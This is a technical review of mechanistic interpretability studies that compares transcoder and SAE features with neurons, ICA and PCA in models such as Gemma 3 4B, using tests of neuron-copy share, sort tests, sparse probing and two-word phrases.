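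In the layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the features in one public transcoder met the 0.6 threshold for near copies of neurons, but they produced 63.8% of its activity. An average token activated 47 features (the transcoder's L0), and about 30 of these were near copies of neurons. On average, these features were therefore active about 18 times as often as the others.

Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron and suggested that transcoders may create features that the model doesn't have. This appears to conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, but Ye and colleagues counted only features, while Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted activations. Most features in a dictionary can be new even when most activations come from features that copy neurons.

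Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise their result as over half of activations in late layers. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of 13 public transcoders. At a threshold of 0.6, measured only at the layer two thirds of the way through, it ranged from 38% to 83%. "Over half" is therefore accurate for many of these transcoders but not all, and the share was usually lower in early layers.

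The copies are also more selective than the originals. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, even after the researchers kept only the 32 strongest neurons on each token. A transcoder can therefore make a neuron look cleaner by omitting its weaker activations.

Neuron features account for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the layer it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the slopes of the transcoder and the real MLP, which show how the output of each responds to a small change in the input. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features. In late layers, an equal number of real neurons did better than the transcoder. The test covers only small changes, so the other features could still matter when the input changes a lot.

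In a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the contributions of neuron features involved in addition reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for counting characters in a line followed the response of a single neuron.

A third case favours the transcoder. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open whether the model itself uses such combinations.

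The starting weights affect how many features copy neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at neuron directions, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. The encoder may have stayed near its starting point, but the decoder began at zero and also ended up aligned with neurons for 93% of features. Far fewer features met the stricter definition of a neuron feature. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a layer equally well even if one resembles the neurons much more, so reconstruction error can't show which one does.

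### Better predictions and worse reconstruction

Pruning neurons and applying the trained linear correction kept Gemma 3 4B's predictions closer to the original model's than replacing the MLP with a transcoder did, although the transcoder gave better reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

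The inference is plausible, but the comparison isn't matched. The neurons were given a linear correction with about 6.6 million weights per layer in this model, trained on about 160 million tokens, partly to bring the predictions closer to the original model's. The paper doesn't report doing the same for the transcoders. Training a transcoder for reconstruction alone doesn't specifically target the errors that matter most for predicting the next token. Training the same linear map on the transcoder's output would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons rather than from the correction.

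The ranking by reconstruction error can also reverse. Across the models tested, adding a direct connection from the layer's input brought the pruned neurons' error below that of the transcoders. The connection improves the fit but doesn't make the description more complete, because it carries information that no active unit represents.

Researchers have also compared transcoders with neurons using attribution graphs, which trace influence from one unit to another. They score each graph by how much of the influence on the output passes through its units instead of through unexplained error. At an L0 of 10 to 100, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons but TopK transcoders did not, so the ranking depends on which transcoders are tested.

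### Sort tests

A sort test measures whether a judge can use examples, without written descriptions, to tell two units apart. Anthropic researchers introduced it in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, partly because SAEs contain clusters of closely related features whose meanings may be hard to distinguish. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's version, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads ten texts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then decides which unit a held-out text belongs to. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

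Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples were each unit's ten strongest activations. The neurons scored noticeably worse than the features when the examples covered the full range, with activations divided into ten equal groups by strength and one example drawn from each.

The comparison used the same model, layer, texts and judge, and counted each sign of a neuron as its own unit. However, the range of activations depends on the pruning. Keeping 128 neurons per token instead of 32 adds weaker activations to the sample, and the neurons' scores fell as more neurons were kept. The result for the full range therefore depends on the pruning threshold.

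High accuracy in a sort test also doesn't prove that a unit has one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to contracts and to recipes, and the ten examples include both. A judge can then assign a new recipe correctly, as long as the other unit doesn't respond to food. The test becomes harder when a unit has more meanings than ten examples can show. This may be why neurons do worse across the full range of activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found several coherent groups per neuron.

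### A phrase test that shows what probes miss

Sparse probing gives neurons their clearest win over transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, which cover subjects such as sentiment, computer code and news headlines. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Neurons had the higher average for all nine pairs of models and dictionaries, including these four:

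| Model | Neurons, one unit | Transcoder, one unit | Neurons, 16 units | Transcoder, 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

The neurons in this test were not pruned, so their L0 was very different from that of the transcoder features. A probe compares activations on positive and negative examples and counts each tie as half, and a unit that is zero on most inputs produces many ties. Suppose a transcoder feature is active on 60% of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4/2, or 0.8, although it has no false positives. A neuron that is always slightly more active on positive examples can score higher.

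The choice of tokens to probe may also affect the results. Kantamneni and colleagues probe only the last token of a text, where a sparse feature may be inactive even if it was active a few words earlier. The *SAEBench* version averages over all tokens, and there the SAE and transcoder for Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher than the neurons. This difference may explain the reversal, but the two tests also use different tasks and measures.

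Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that transcoders did better on tasks about particular pairs of words, and built a test with 1,500 common phrases such as "social security". The negative examples were hard, since half contained the first word without the second and the other half the second without the first. Transcoders beat neurons in every one of the first six layers. With one unit, the transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.988, depending on the layer, and neurons had 0.854 to 0.891. With eight units, neurons reached 0.982 to 0.991. (The paper's main text gives neurons an AUC of 0.988, but in its detailed results that number belongs to the transcoder with one unit.)

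For each phrase, they then took the best single unit and looked at the text that activated it most strongly in a large collection of web pages. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons.

A neuron can do well on the probe because the probe covers only the examples in the test. For example, a neuron whose activation is 2 on "social security", 1 on the near misses and 20 on football results would separate the test examples perfectly, with an AUC of 1, yet anyone who read its strongest examples would call it a football neuron. A high probing score shows that a unit carries information about a concept, but not that the unit responds mainly to that concept. With thousands of neurons to choose from, some are likely to carry the information by accident.

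Probing also could not distinguish two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder and a Matryoshka version, which had similar AUCs. However, the strongest example contained the phrase for only 2.6% of the chosen units in the TopK transcoder, compared with 21.7% in the Matryoshka version.

Checking one example per unit is a strict test, because a neuron that responds to "social security" but slightly more strongly to "welfare" would fail it. The result of 0.0% means that none of the chosen neurons responds most strongly to its phrase. It doesn't mean that the neurons are inactive on the phrases, since inactive neurons could not separate the examples. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, did better at 20.1%, perhaps because such models have many more neurons.

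### SAE probes and logistic regression

The whole activation vector may be better for detecting a concept than either neurons or SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with logistic regression and four other standard methods trained on the activation vectors of Gemma-2-9B. They expected SAEs to help most when labelled data were scarce or unreliable, because a few meaningful units should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activation values.

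To keep the comparison fair, they used validation data to pick the best of several methods for each task, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the set improved results on separate test data. Picking the best of many SAEs on the test data would have made SAEs look better than they are. Shabalin and Piotrowski's probing scores have a milder version of this problem, because they chose the best layer for each task by its test score. This helped both of their methods, so the ranking of the two is more reliable than the scores.

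With plenty of data, the imagined researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Plain logistic regression outperformed an SAE probe when some labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

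An SAE computes its features from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. They could help only by presenting that information in a more convenient form. The result is strong evidence that these SAEs don't do this for the concepts tested. It doesn't rank SAEs against neurons or show that the features are unreadable, since logistic regression needs labels and can't discover a concept that nobody has labeled.

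Readable features helped diagnose a failure. One probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used eight SAE features, including one described as representing objects and materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and when the researchers kept only the one for living rooms, the AUC on translated sentences rose by 0.024.

### ICA, PCA and random directions

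The classical decompositions take much less compute to fit than an SAE. ICA first removes the mean and rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, then searches for directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that earlier studies underestimated ICA because ordinary software often fails on language models. On GPT-2 Small, the usual procedure succeeded for two of 12 layers. Dividing each activation vector by its length raised this to eight, and accepting a fit when 95% of the components had settled raised it to ten.

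Dividing by length also rules out differences in length as the cause of heavy tails. After the division, random directions in three models had an excess kurtosis near zero, SAE directions had clearly more, and ICA directions had the most. ICA's result is expected because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't aim for high kurtosis.

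Liu and Han's annotators labelled 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components with high confidence and found only eight unclear. A second annotator tested the 127 labels on new sentences and judged 121 supported. But nobody labelled SAE features, PCA directions or random directions in the same way, so the audit can't show that ICA is better than any of them.

In sparse probing, ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs. It also beat Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries, a comparison in which the numbers of units are closer. The number of units active per token (L0) still differed, because every ICA component has some value on every token. If each sign of a component counts as a unit, a full ICA fit for Gemma 2 2B has 4,608 units, and about 2,304 of them are active at once. The probing result supports the claim that ICA finds useful directions, but not that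 it describes activations sparsely.

Liu and Han also deleted the units most associated with a class of texts and checked whether a probe for that class failed while other probes still worked. ICA did better than the SAEs at small and moderate numbers of deletions, but the SAEs matched or beat it at large numbers. Deleting the same number of units removes a larger share of the ICA basis than of an SAE's dictionary, and synthetic tests have shown that deletion scores can rank SAEs wrongly.

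Chen and colleagues found that SAEs clearly outperformed ICA. In Gemma-2-9B, SAE features had an explanation score of about 0.64, twice that of ICA, the best of the other methods. Deleting the most active SAE features reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 78%, 1.3 times the effect for ICA. According to their description, they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so part of this drop may come from reconstruction error. The explanation score avoids that problem but may be higher for sparse units because they are inactive on most tokens and so easier to predict.

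Explanation scores may also be higher for units that respond to single words. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text an ICA component needs to become active. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A method can therefore raise its average score by finding more units that need little context.

ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. For the middle-ranked ICA component that Liu and Han list for Gemma, the closest SAE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.43. The best match among 16,384 random directions would be about 0.09, so the overlap is more than chance, but 0.43 is well below the usual threshold for a match. ICA also finds at most one component per dimension, so it can't list every feature in a layer that has more features than dimensions.

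### Rankings that hold and rankings that change

| Comparison | Result | How far it depends on the test |
|---|---|---|
| ICA and PCA | ICA is better | Holds for probing, explanation scores and deletion |
| Neurons and transcoders, strongest examples | About equal | Requires pruned neurons, split by sign |
| Neurons and transcoders, full range of activations | Transcoders are better | Holds with the same judge and texts, but the gap depends on how many neurons are kept |
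| Neurons and transcoders, two-word phrases | Transcoders are better | Holds in every layer tested and with one or eight units |
| Neurons and SAEs, circuit size | About equal | SAEs are ahead with a weaker attribution method |
| Neurons and transcoders, effect on predictions | Neurons are better | Only the neurons received a trained correction |
| Neurons and learned features, general probing | Studies disagree | Changes with the tasks, tokens and measure |
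| ICA and SAEs | Studies disagree | SAEs lead on explanation scores, and ICA is competitive in probing |

The best supported difference between learned features and neurons is that transcoders do better on phrases and weak activations. This finding is about what the units respond to, while the evidence that neurons are closer to the model's own computation comes from tests of slopes and predictions, so the two don't contradict each other. There is good reason to use a transcoder when searching a model for a rare phrase, but neurons are worth trying first when tracing how a late layer affects the next word.
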